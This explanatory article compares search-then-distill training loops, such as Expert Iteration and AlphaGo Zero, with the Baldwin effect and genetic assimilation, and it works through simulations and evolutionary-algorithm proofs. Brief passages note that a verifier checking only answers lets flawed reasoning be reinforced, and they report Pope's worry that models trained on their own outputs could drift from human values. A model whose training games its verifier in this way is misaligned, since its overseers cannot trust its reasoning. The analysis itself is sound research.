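# Search-then-distill training loops as an engineered Baldwin effect

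## What search-then-distill loops are and what the Baldwin effect is

A search-then-distill loop is a way of training a neural network on its own rare successes. The network, or a search program built on it, tries many possibilities. A check picks out the attempts that worked, and training then makes the network more likely to produce them directly. The next round starts from the improved network. Go programs have learned this way, and so have language models that solve mathematics problems and write code. The process resembles the Baldwin effect, an idea from evolutionary biology about how behavior that animals first had to learn can become innate.

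Suppose a language model solves a certain algebra problem once in a hundred tries. An engineer who knows the answer has the model write 300 solutions. About three should be right, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 95%. The engineer trains the model on only the correct solutions, and afterwards it solves the problem eight times out of ten. The engineer then moves on to a harder problem, which the improved model solves once in a hundred tries, and repeats the process.

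The model in this example is a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible moves or outputs. Training raised the probability of a right answer from 1% to 80% by changing the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that persist between uses. Writing 300 solutions is a *search*, in which the system tries many possibilities at the time of use. A Go program searches by exploring a tree of moves and replies. The answer key is the *verifier*, which is anything that decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as the rules of a game or a set of software tests. The training step is *distillation*, in which a network learns to produce directly what a slower or better-informed process produced.

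Each solution also contains a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The engineer trains the model on that text too, so it also learns how to reach the answer. But the engineer checks only the final answer against the answer key, so a solution that reaches the right number through a mistake also passes, and training reinforces the mistake.

Search can be useful even when the engineer already has the answer, because a network often can't learn a hard task from questions and answers alone. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study one such task, parity. The network must tell whether an odd number of certain bits in a string are ones, without being told which bits count. Learning this directly from examples is computationally hard. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer (the type of network behind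 language models) can learn parity when the intermediate steps are written out, and that it then learns to compute the answer directly as training removes those steps one at a time.

They call the outcome internalization. Let h_θ be the network with weights θ, and let P be a slow procedure that uses this network, perhaps many times. New weights θ′ internalize the procedure if h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x and the new network takes less time than the procedure. Their examples from board games are Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 and Google's Go program AlphaGo Zero of 2017, both of which adjusted their weights to reproduce the results of a slow search for the next move.

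In the parity case, a teacher supplies the intermediate steps, but a search-then-distill loop has to find them. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical account of this search. It models reasoning as movement across a graph of states, and search identifies the important steps. A smaller model can then learn the large-scale pattern of those steps and generate reasoning paths more efficiently.

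### The Baldwin effect

In the 1890s biologists were arguing over whether offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life, as followers of Lamarck believed. In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a mechanism he called organic selection, through which natural selection could make acquired traits seem to be inherited even though they were not.

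One of Baldwin's illustrations is a hypothetical species that holds objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Under pressure, some members learn to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers, and this grip is so useful that the young who fail to learn it die. Each generation has to learn it again. Baldwin wrote that such learned adaptations are "really reproduced in succeeding generations, although not physically inherited". Learning keeps the species alive long enough for chance variations to gradually make the grip instinctive.

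*How to Shift Bias* (1996), by the computer scientist Peter Turney, describes the modern version of the Baldwin effect in two phases. In the first, selection favors learning. Half an instinct is normally useless, but an animal that can learn the other half gets the benefit of the whole, so genes that are only partly right survive. Biologists say that learning smooths the fitness landscape, because an organism born near an isolated peak can cover the remaining distance by learning, which in effect gives the peak slopes. In the second phase, selection favors instinct. Learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so individuals that need less of it do better. This phase depends on a stable environment, because learning keeps its advantage where the right behavior changes faster than genes can follow.

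Computer scientists took up the idea after Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated it in a short simulation. Biologists have been less enthusiastic. Cattell's *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin* (1896) accepted the point but denied that the factor was new, because if the ability to learn is itself an inborn variation, Baldwin's factor is ordinary natural selection acting on chance variation. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, still saw no clear empirical evidence for Baldwin effects.

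The two-phase version differs somewhat from Baldwin's own. Le's *Organic Selection and Social Heredity* traces it to the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who named the effect in 1953 and was skeptical of it. Baldwin also thought that where the young easily learn from others, selection may favor more flexibility and break up instincts. Simpson's version is the relevant one for training loops because it describes innate behavior replacing learned behavior.

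### Waddington's fruit flies

The best-known experiment on a trait that comes to appear without its original trigger is in Waddington (1953), *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, and it did not involve learning. Waddington kept pupae of a wild Edinburgh strain of fruit fly at 40 °C for four hours, about a day after the pupal case had formed. Some of the adults had a gap in one of the small cross-veins of the wing, or lacked the vein entirely. Without the heat, no fly of that strain showed the defect.

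Waddington then bred two lines, giving every generation the same heat shock. He bred only from flies with the defect in the upward line and only from flies without it in the downward line. In the first treated generation, 34% of flies developed the defect. The upward line dipped to about 23%, reached 62% in generation 5 and stayed near 97% from generation 20 on. Some of the jump at generation 5 came about because Waddington had by then narrowed the treatment to the most sensitive period, 21 to 23 hours after the case formed, and the downward line jumped too. The downward line fell to 7% in generation 16, then rose for reasons Waddington could not easily explain, and ended at 14%.

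In each generation, Waddington also raised some pupae of the upward line at normal temperature, without the heat shock. For thirteen generations, none of them had the defect. A few flies with it appeared in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up 1–2% of the unshocked flies. Waddington bred from these flies and produced four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had the defect at 25 °C with no shock.

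Many genes contributed to the defect, and Waddington argued that the original strain already carried the variants, in combinations too weak to produce it without the heat shock. Selection concentrated these variants until the defect appeared without the shock. The flies' reaction to heat had not rewritten their genes. Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues later revisited the experiment with modern DNA sequencing and found that newly arising mutations can also drive the result, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes.

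Waddington called the process *genetic assimilation*. Through selection, a trait that first needed an outside trigger comes to appear without it. People often use the term as a synonym for the Baldwin effect, a usage that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and colleagues describe as sometimes misleading and that Santos and colleagues reject. In the Baldwin effect, the organism's own adjustment has to help it survive. The missing vein didn't benefit the flies, and Waddington had picked it arbitrarily from several defects that the heat produced. A neural network that finds a winning move by search and later plays it without searching looks like Baldwin's case. A network that shows a behavior only under a special prompt, until its trainers select for that behavior and it appears without the prompt, looks more like Waddington's flies.

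### How far the comparison goes

The correspondence between the Baldwin effect and a search-then-distill loop runs as follows.

| Baldwin effect | Search-then-distill loop |
|---|---|
| Genes | Weights |
| Learning during life | Search at the time of use |
| The organism's ability to recognize success | The verifier |
| Selection over generations | Training over rounds |
| Instinct | Success without the search |

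Turney gives the best reason to treat the comparison as more than a figure of speech. Turney describes the effect, in its most general sense, as "simultaneous search in two distinct but related spaces", which does not appear to require evolution. The two spaces are the behaviors an animal might learn and the genes it might have, or the answers a language model might write and the weights it might have. Turney offered this general account as a conjecture and tested it only with an evolutionary algorithm.

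The analogy is imperfect. Evolution works on a population, while many loops train a single network. Turney's second phase also depends on learning carrying a fitness penalty, whereas a loop can make direct success more likely even if search carries no penalty. The largest difference is that training copies the solutions that search found into the weights. Lamarck's followers believed in this kind of *write-back*, which Baldwin wanted to do without.

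The closest published comparison is about prompts instead of search. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) compare a model's weights to genes and its use of the prompt to plasticity, the capacity of one set of genes to produce different forms in different conditions. Their example of plasticity is a water flea that grows a helmet only when it detects chemicals from predators. They trained small transformers to give each of 1,623 kinds of handwritten character one of two labels. Every prompt included a labeled example of the character being tested, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it.

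When the labels stayed fixed throughout training, the models relied on the prompt at first and gradually shifted to their weights, which Ku and colleagues compare to genetic assimilation. But when the prompts were always right, the models kept copying from them even though the labels never changed. On a second task, predicting points on a wave, models in a moderately stable setting relied on their weights first and the prompt later. So whether a behavior moves into the weights depends on how hard each strategy is to learn as well as on how stable the environment is. Ku and colleagues say their analogy concerns function, not mechanism. They leave open whether early reliance on the prompt speeds up learning in the weights, which would be the Baldwin effect proper.

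Other machine-learning papers use the term "Baldwin effect" for something other than search-then-distill loops, or mention it only in passing. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) evolve starting weights and settings from which a network learns quickly. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the term to methods that throw away what the inner round of learning found and keep only a better starting point. This is closer to Baldwin's idea than a loop that keeps the solution. *Neural Thickets* (2026) compares the weights of a pretrained model to a genome surrounded by useful adaptations. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) gives the effect as one motivation for evolving some layers of a network and training others, but warns that this split does not demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

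*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* discusses a method closer to search-then-distill loops, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores sampled answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The paper argues that RLVR is a genuine process of selection, with blind variation and selective retention, but it draws on Campbell's evolutionary theory of knowledge, not on Baldwin. None of these works fully develops the comparison between search-then-distill loops and the Baldwin effect.

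### When a behavior counts as ingrained

A behavior is *ingrained* if the trained network produces it without the search, hint or prompt that first brought it out. Researchers can test this by removing that aid and seeing whether the behavior remains, as Waddington did by raising some pupae without the heat shock. The result is usually a matter of degree and needs a baseline for comparison. In Waddington's selected lines, 67% to 95% of flies had the defect without the shock, compared with none in the original strain.

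The choice of which aid to remove also matters. The model in the algebra example no longer needs 300 tries, but it may still need its chain of thought. Tsilivis and colleagues removed the chain of thought in stages from small transformers that had learned to keep a running count. The networks could learn to give the final state directly, but as they internalized more steps, their accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution. A behavior can therefore pass the test on familiar inputs and fail it on others. Ku and colleagues used a stricter version of the test, in which they gave the model a prompt that contradicted what its weights had stored and measured which of the two its answer followed.

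We can understand any such case by asking four questions: what did the searching, what determined success, what training copied into the weights, and what the network still does without the search, hint or prompt. In the algebra example, the model searched by sampling, the answer key determined which attempts succeeded, and training copied whole solutions into the weights, whether or not their reasoning was sound. To answer the last question, the engineer could ask the model for a single solution, then for an answer with no working, then for the answer to a problem it had never seen.

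## A simulation in which learning guides evolution, and what copying changes

In the simulation that Hinton and Nowlan published in 1987, each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network helps only if all 20 are right. An organism with 19 right does no better than one with none. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions, or alleles. Allele 1 makes the connection permanently right, and allele 0 makes it permanently wrong. The third, written as a question mark, leaves a switch that the organism can set during its life.

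The organism learns by guessing. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and it keeps the settings if they produce the one good network. It learns nothing from a failed trial, because all the wrong networks are equally useless. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the exact settings. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gets up to 1,000 trials. At the start, each gene is a 0 with probability 0.25, a 1 with probability 0.25 and a question mark with probability 0.5. An organism that succeeds on trial i has the fitness

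F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000.

An organism born with the right network needs no trials and has a fitness of 20, while one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each child mixes the genes of two parents. Children don't inherit the settings their parents learned, so a child that inherits a question mark has to guess again.

### How guessing helps evolution

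Each gene has a 0.75 probability of being a 1 or a question mark, so the chance that an organism has no wrong gene is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.0032. Only about three organisms in the first thousand can succeed. About two thirds of their genes are question marks, which leaves about 13 to learn, with 8,192 possible combinations. A thousand random trials would find the right combination about 11% of the time. Organisms with fewer question marks do much better, and averaging over all possible numbers of question marks raises the chance to about 18%.

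That works out to one success in about 1,800 organisms, or roughly one every two generations at the starting frequencies. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, estimated about two successes per generation. But that estimate assumes each organism has 10 switches, which is the average for the whole population. The few organisms with no wrong gene have more on average.

Learning saves effort because making a guess takes far fewer resources than producing an organism. It doesn't reduce the number of networks that have to be tried. If 1,800 organisms make up to 1,000 guesses each, they make up to 1.8 million guesses in total. A population with half 1s, half 0s and no switches would produce the good network about once in a million births. Hinton and Nowlan's central claim is that each learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a whole new organism.

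Learning also gives selection a slope to climb. Harvey calculated the average fitness of organisms that have no wrong genes but still have some switches to learn:

| Switches left to learn | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 13 | 2.11 |
| 20 | 1.01 |

Without learning, every row except the first would have a fitness of 1, so selection would have no differences to act on until a perfect organism appeared by chance.

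Even so, little happens for several generations. A successful organism usually mates with one that carries several 0s, and most of their children inherit at least one. Belew found that successful organisms still slightly raise the population's share of 1s and question marks, because they leave more children. Eventually two successful organisms mate with each other. Their children have no 0s, many of them also succeed, and the 0s disappear from the population within a few generations. In Harvey's runs this takeoff typically came between generations 5 and 15. Hinton and Nowlan never saw evolution without learning solve the same problem.

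### Recognizing success has to come first

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that the simulated organism must be able to recognize success, since it stops guessing when it has the good network. Without this ability, its switches would keep changing and it would lose the network on the next trial. They conclude that the ability must precede the Baldwin effect, and that some traits now fixed in the genes may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors pursued. Belew thought it far-fetched that an organism would know its own wiring was correct, but not that it would know when it had found a good thing.

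In a search-then-distill loop, the verifier has the job of recognizing a good result. The simulation makes this job look safer than it is, because the network that the organism recognizes is also, by construction, the one that raises its fitness. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when evaluation favors a behavior that doesn't raise fitness. Individuals in the model choose between two actions with some inherited probability, and the best probability depends on the environment. Some individuals can also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the one that scores highest. If the evaluation has the wrong target, measured performance keeps improving while true performance doesn't, and generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong behavior sooner.

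In that model, natural selection still acts on real outcomes and can correct the error, though perhaps slowly. A training loop often has no separate check of this kind. The verifier both ends the search and determines what the network will learn from, so the verifier's mistakes persist unless engineers test the network in some other way.

### Why the last switches stay learned

The table of fitness values also shows why evolution in this model rarely replaces every switch with a fixed setting. Going from 13 switches to 10 nearly quadruples an organism's expected fitness, while going from five to none adds about 3%. As Hinton and Nowlan noticed, an organism with only a few switches left almost always finds the right settings in its first few dozen trials, so selection barely favors organisms born with them.

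Later researchers disagreed about what would happen if the simulation ran longer. In Hinton and Nowlan's published graph, question marks appear to level off at about 45% of all genes. Belew's version leveled off at about 30%, and Belew expected the figure to fall very slowly to zero. Harvey showed that Belew's prediction was wrong. Once the first successful organism appears, half the population's genes typically descend from it within ten generations, so the question marks it carried become common. After that, selection is so weak that chance decides whether 1s or question marks take over at many of the remaining positions. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one gene had become a question mark in every organism by generation 500. The model has no mutation, so a 1 could never return at that position.

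Fontanari and Santos (2017) saw this as a serious gap in the evidence. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, they argue that the original simulation showed only that evolution favors the ability to learn, and that the question marks must also disappear to demonstrate the Baldwin effect. They ran the model many thousands of times, continuing each run until all the organisms were identical. In 16.7% of runs, every gene ended as a 1, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimated the chance without learning at about 9 in 100 million, extrapolating from easier starting conditions. Learning therefore made the complete instinct far more likely, although most runs still ended without it.

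They also found that 1,000 trials are too many: by their formula, the chance of a complete instinct is highest at around 250 trials for a network of this size. With more trials, learning is so easy that being born with the answer is hardly an advantage, and with fewer, most organisms can't learn at all. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, had already seen the same effect in networks that evolved to recognize patterns. Evolution was slow with either no learning or too much, and fastest when members of the same generation received different amounts of training, probably because some of them always had too little to make up for poor genes. Morgan (2020) describes the general trade-off: flexibility helps a useful trait appear sooner, but theory suggests that the trait then takes longer to become fixed in the genes.

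### The critics, and a reply from deep learning

Other critics doubted that learning was needed. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that without learning, mating would break up the good combination even if evolution found it. But when Santos and colleagues started the model with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, evolution without learning reached the good network in about as many generations as evolution with learning.

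A rough calculation shows why the starting frequencies matter. Suppose one perfect organism appears among 999 others whose fitness is 1. It takes part in about 39 of the next 1,000 matings. In Fontanari and Santos's version of the model, its partner contributes between 1 and 19 of the child's genes, with each number equally likely. If half the partner's genes are 1s, about two of the 39 children are perfect too, and the combination spreads. If only a quarter are 1s, as in the original simulation, the average is about 0.7 and the combination tends to die out. With learning at those same frequencies, the partner's question marks are also harmless, so about six of the children have no wrong gene. Hinton and Nowlan were therefore right about their own settings, but they shouldn't have treated the result as general. Fontanari and Santos found that learning even lowers the chance of a complete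 instinct when question marks are rare at the start.

In *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, Ancel (2000) objected that models in which learning speeds up evolution assume that one form is best and all others are equally bad. Hinton and Nowlan had conceded much of this, writing that biologists who think evolution already has smooth hills to climb should find the Baldwin effect of little interest.

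Fernando and colleagues took up the dispute in 2018. They accepted that the effect appears only under some settings of the 1987 model, but demonstrated it on harder tasks. In one of these, a network was given ten points from a sine wave and had five training steps to fit the whole curve. Evolution selected starting weights by how well the network did after those steps, then discarded the changes made by training. Each network faced different waves, so no single curve could fit them all. The starting weights still evolved until the untrained network already produced a sine wave, which a few training steps could stretch or shift to fit the data.

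The experiment showed that a Baldwinian process can shape real neural networks. But it doesn't fully answer the critics, who had asked whether learning helps evolution fix one particular behavior. The right behavior kept changing in these tasks, and evolution produced better learners rather than instincts. Fernando and colleagues also say that the starting weights absorbed a bias toward learning the right kind of thing.

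### Selection and write-back

The main objection to calling search-then-distill loops a Baldwin effect is that write-back makes distillation Lamarckian. In the 1987 model, write-back would mean that a successful parent replaced each question mark in its genes with the setting that had worked, then passed those genes on.

Hinton and Nowlan explain why write-back would be hard for animals. To put an acquired trait into the genes, some mechanism would have to work out which genetic changes would produce it. That means working backwards through development and learning, which is generally very hard even when the desired trait is known. Backpropagation, which Hinton described with Rumelhart and Williams in 1986, gives neural networks a partial way around this problem. It calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's output. This shows which way to move each weight, though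 not its final value, and many small moves are usually enough to produce a new behavior.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, uses this difference to argue against biological analogies more broadly. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to a prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did, and leave safety methods behind. A generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, but almost all of that learning is lost when the animals die. Evolution keeps only a slight change in which genes are common. Human culture passes on some of what each generation has learned, which Pope likens to distillation. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what it learns survives in the culture, Pope estimates that culture advances about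 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

On Pope's account, human abilities leapt when culture began to preserve learning that had mostly been lost when individuals died. AI developers don't train billions of short-lived learners and throw away what they learned, so Pope sees no comparable gain for AI from preserving lost learning. A search-then-distill loop fits this argument well because it keeps what the search found. By Pope's reasoning, human culture is a better model for the loop than genetic evolution.

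Pope is more concerned about models that learn from their own outputs. Training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it likely to do similar things in similar situations, which Pope considers manageable. But when each model learns from text that an earlier one produced, strange feedback loops could lead the models away from human values, and the long-term effects are harder to predict. Part of the Baldwin comparison still holds despite Pope's argument. The argument concerns what happens to a solution after the search has found it, whereas Hinton and Nowlan's result is largely about how a search makes rare successes available for selection at all.

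*Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) tries to measure the benefit of write-back by simulating organisms on a grid. Each organism could rest, harvest food or divide, and learned from experience which to do. When parents passed on part of what they had learned, the population filled at least 95% of the grid in all 20 runs, after an average of 2,290 rounds. To test whether the content of the learning mattered, the researchers also gave offspring random changes of the same overall size. When these changes were scattered over all the situations an organism might face, only 2 of 20 runs succeeded. When they affected the same situations as the real learning, and by the same amounts, 18 of 20 succeeded, with an average of 7,160 rounds if each failure is counted as 20,000. Inherited learning therefore did help, but much of its apparent advantage over random changes depended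 on which situations those changes affected and by how much.

A further test removed the inherited preferences from newborns and changed nothing else. The number of successful runs fell from 20 to 6. Faster learning in the newborns made up much of the loss, which suggests that inheritance helped largely by sparing them from learning everything from scratch.

### How copying can trap a search

Copying a solution is fast and clearly helps under smooth conditions. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior is rare at first, while a population that inherits its learning doesn't have to wait for a lucky lineage to spread. Copying has a drawback when the nearest improvement leads away from the best solution.

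Fernando and colleagues compared Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance using a simulated cheetah. Each controller went through ten consecutive episodes. Under Baldwinian inheritance, its weights returned to their inherited values at the start of every episode, and its offspring received those values. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the learned weights carried over from one episode to the next and then to the offspring. In one task, the target speed rose slightly each episode, so the last episode's solution was a good start for the next, and the Lamarckian cheetahs did best. In the other, the cheetah had to alternate between running forwards and backwards. The Baldwinian cheetahs learned to do both, while the Lamarckian ones only ran backwards and scored worse than cheetahs that didn't learn at all. Each method had only one or two runs on this task, and the Lamarckian controllers also weren't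 reset between episodes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of inheritance.

A proof in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) makes the reason clearer. The paper compares three versions of a very simple evolutionary algorithm. Each version keeps a single string of n bits. In each iteration, it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

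The versions differ in how they use a hill climber, a routine that repeatedly makes the best one-bit change until no change helps. The Darwinian version doesn't use it. The Lamarckian version runs it on the new string and keeps the improved result. The Baldwinian version also runs it, but keeps the original string and gives it the improved result's score.

The test problem is deliberately deceptive. It divides the string into blocks of k bits, and the goal is to fill every block with 1s, from left to right. Each completed block earns k points. The first incomplete block earns more points the fewer 1s it has. With blocks of four, 0000 earns three points, 0001 earns two, 0011 earns one and 0111 earns none, while 1111 earns four and lets the next block start scoring. A string whose first incomplete block is 0000 is at a local optimum, because changing any one bit in that block lowers the score.

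The Darwinian version can escape only by flipping all four zeros in the same iteration, which takes on the order of n⁴ iterations. The Lamarckian version needs to flip only three, because the hill climber turns 0111 into 1111. But if it flips only one or two, the hill climber resets the block to 0000, and the algorithm keeps that result.

The Baldwinian version keeps its partial steps. It scores 0001 and 0011 exactly as it scores 0000, because the hill climber leads from all of them to the same place. The string can therefore wander among them, one flip at a time, with no penalty. Sooner or later it reaches 0111, the hill climber finds 1111, and the score goes up. This takes only about n iterations per block. Benito and colleagues prove how the total time grows with n for any fixed block length k:

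| Version | What it keeps | Iterations | Evaluations, if a hill-climbing step costs n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The mutated string | n^(k+1) | n^(k+1) |
| Lamarckian | The improved string | n^k | n^(k+1) |
| Baldwinian | The mutated string, with the improved score | n^2 | n^4 |

With blocks of four, doubling the length of the string multiplies the number of iterations by about 32 for the Darwinian version, 16 for the Lamarckian and 4 for the Baldwinian. With blocks of two, the Lamarckian and Baldwinian versions tie.

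The last column is the fairer comparison because it includes the work of hill climbing, where each step may require testing all n possible one-bit changes. The Lamarckian version stores its improvements, so it usually needs only a few steps per iteration. The Baldwinian version doesn't, so many of its supposedly complete blocks still contain a zero. The hill climber has to repair these blocks every time it evaluates a string, which can take about n steps. On this count the Baldwinian version is the slowest for blocks of two and level with the others for blocks of three. The bounds given by Benito and colleagues already put it ahead at k = 4, with n⁴ against n⁵, although they write that it wins for k > 4. If hill climbing takes much less computation on a particular problem, the Lamarckian version could come down to about n^k, and the Baldwinian advantage is then certain only from k = 5.

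The problem was designed to expose this weakness, so Benito and colleagues also tested larger versions of the algorithms, with whole populations, on two standard graph problems. In the first, the aim is to choose as many points as possible with no two connected. On large graphs with randomly placed connections, the average set had 30.7 points under Darwinian evolution, 37.8 under Lamarckian and 42.1 under Baldwinian, while a specialized solver found 45.6. The Baldwinian method was best or statistically tied for best on all six kinds of graph. In the second problem, the aim is to divide the points into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. The Lamarckian and Baldwinian methods performed almost equally well on it.

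Every method had the same budget of 40,000 evaluations, which didn't include the local search. On one set of large graphs in the first problem, Baldwinian runs took about 20 seconds and Lamarckian runs took 3.4 seconds. The local search in that problem was also unusually limited, since it could remove points that broke the rule but couldn't add new ones.

Copying also made Lamarckian populations less diverse than Baldwinian ones throughout. On the first problem, the Baldwinian method found more distinct best solutions as well, about 14,300 against 440 on one set of small graphs. On the second problem, the Lamarckian method found roughly twice as many distinct solutions as the Baldwinian one on the same type of graph, even though its population was very uniform at any moment. A population can evidently lose diversity and still visit many good solutions over time, provided they lie close together.

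### What carries over to gradient training

Training a neural network by gradient steps is closer to the Lamarckian algorithm than to the Baldwinian one, but it preserves more of the alternatives. The Lamarckian algorithm replaces the old string with the improved one. A training step on a successful answer makes that answer more likely and usually makes the others less likely, but they remain possible. The severity of the trap therefore depends on how unlikely they become. If repeated training cuts an unusual approach from one try in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a search with 300 tries will usually miss it. Researchers have looked for this kind of lost variety in language models.

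How badly copying can mislead a loop depends heavily on what the verifier accepts. In the deceptive-blocks problem, the hill climber copies partial improvements that lead away from the goal. In Hinton and Nowlan's problem, the organism can recognize only complete success, and write-back would have been a shortcut because it would have turned all the switches that the first successful organism had learned into correct genes at once. An answer key in mathematics is more like Hinton and Nowlan's problem. A verifier that gives partial credit can be like the deceptive-blocks problem if the easiest way to earn the credit isn't a step toward a full solution.

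The question marks that persist in the simulation don't carry over to distillation in the same form. Evolution selects organisms by how well they do after learning, so when learning is quick, there is little selection against the remaining faults in their genes. Similarly, a policy that is right half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a loop that scored only the outcome of the whole search would put almost no pressure on the policy to improve. Distillation trains on the successful attempts, so it can keep pushing the policy toward success on the first try.

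Mating breaks up good combinations in the simulation, but it has no direct counterpart when engineers train a single network. Interference between tasks is somewhat similar, because the same weights serve many problems and a change that helps with one can harm another. Shared weights also let what the network learns from one problem help with the next. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms faced one problem with one answer, so the simulation can't show what either effect would do.

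## Tree search copied into a network: Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 two groups independently described a training loop in which a neural network learns a board game from its own tree search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called the method Expert Iteration and tested it on the game of Hex. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used much the same method to build the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Unlike Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, a tree search uses the result of each trial to decide what to try next, so it can find good moves in games with far too many possibilities for blind guessing.

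### How Monte Carlo tree search works

A game tree starts from the current position and branches at every legal move, then at every reply, and so on. Monte Carlo tree search builds a small part of this tree by simulating many games. For each move a in a position s, it records n(s,a), the number of times it has tried the move, and r(s,a), the total reward from those tries. Each simulation has four steps:

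1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves through the part of the tree it has already built, always taking the move with the highest score.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. It plays random moves from there to the end of the game to see who wins.
4. It adds the result to the records of every move along the path.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Anthony and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per move. The usual score in the first step is

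UCT(s,a) = r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c√(log n(s)/n(s,a)),

where n(s) counts all visits to the position. The first term is the move's average result. The second is larger for moves that the search has neglected, and the constant c sets how much this matters.

Suppose that after 1,000 simulations one move has won 360 of its 600 tries and another has won 10 of its 20. With c = 0.25, the setting for plain search in the Hex experiments, the first move scores 0.627 and the second 0.647. The search therefore tries the second move next, although it has won a smaller share of its tries. If that move keeps losing, its average falls and the search rarely tries it.

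### Expert Iteration on Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Anthony and colleagues used a board of 9 by 9 cells. They call the tree search the expert and the neural network the apprentice. The search finds strong moves, but it is slow and has to start again in every new position. The network chooses a move almost at once and can apply what it has learned to positions it has never seen. One round of the loop runs as follows:

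1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records its preferred moves.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate those preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger.

There are two obvious ways to turn a search into something a network can imitate. One is to record only the move the search chose, a*. The loss, which training tries to make small, is then

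L = −log π(a*|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a. Anthony and colleagues call this a chosen-action target. Their alternative, the tree-policy target, uses the share of simulations that went to each move:

L = −Σ n(s,a)/n(s) · log π(a|s), summed over all moves a.

The difference matters when two moves are about equally good. Suppose the search tries one move 5,100 times and the other 4,900 times. A network that puts 90% on the first and 10% on the second has a chosen-action loss of 0.11, and one with the percentages reversed has a loss of 2.30. Under the tree-policy target, the losses are 1.18 and 1.23. Training on the tree-policy target is therefore influenced less by choices that hardly affect the game and more by positions where one move is clearly better.

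The researchers trained one network on chosen-action targets and another on tree-policy targets, using 100,000 positions. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively. But the tree-policy network was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games.

Three more batches of 100,000 positions added another 120 points. The apprentice then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. This 54% win rate is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. The network chose its moves without look-ahead, while the search ran 10,000 simulations per move.

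Anthony and colleagues then used the apprentice to guide the search. They added the bonus 100 · π(a|s)/(n(s,a) + 1) to each move's score, so that the search began with moves the network rated as probable and relied more on its own results as they accumulated. The guided search won 97% of games against the plain search. Running the network doubled the time per simulation, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original plain search. The network added about 600 Elo points, while doubling the simulations added about 42.

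The loop can continue because the apprentice's progress also strengthens the search it imitates. If the search were fixed, an apprentice that matched it would have nothing more to learn from it. In a longer run, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts playing with it. By the removal test, those experts' level of play had become ingrained in the later apprentices.

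Starting from the same network, Expert Iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE, a standard method that makes moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, when each ran 10,000 search simulations.

### AlphaGo Zero's rules and its loss

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a simpler search that relies more on the network. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability p(a) for every move and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts whether the player to move will win. When the search reaches a new position, it uses v to evaluate it instead of playing random moves to the end of the game.

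At each step within the tree, the search takes the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

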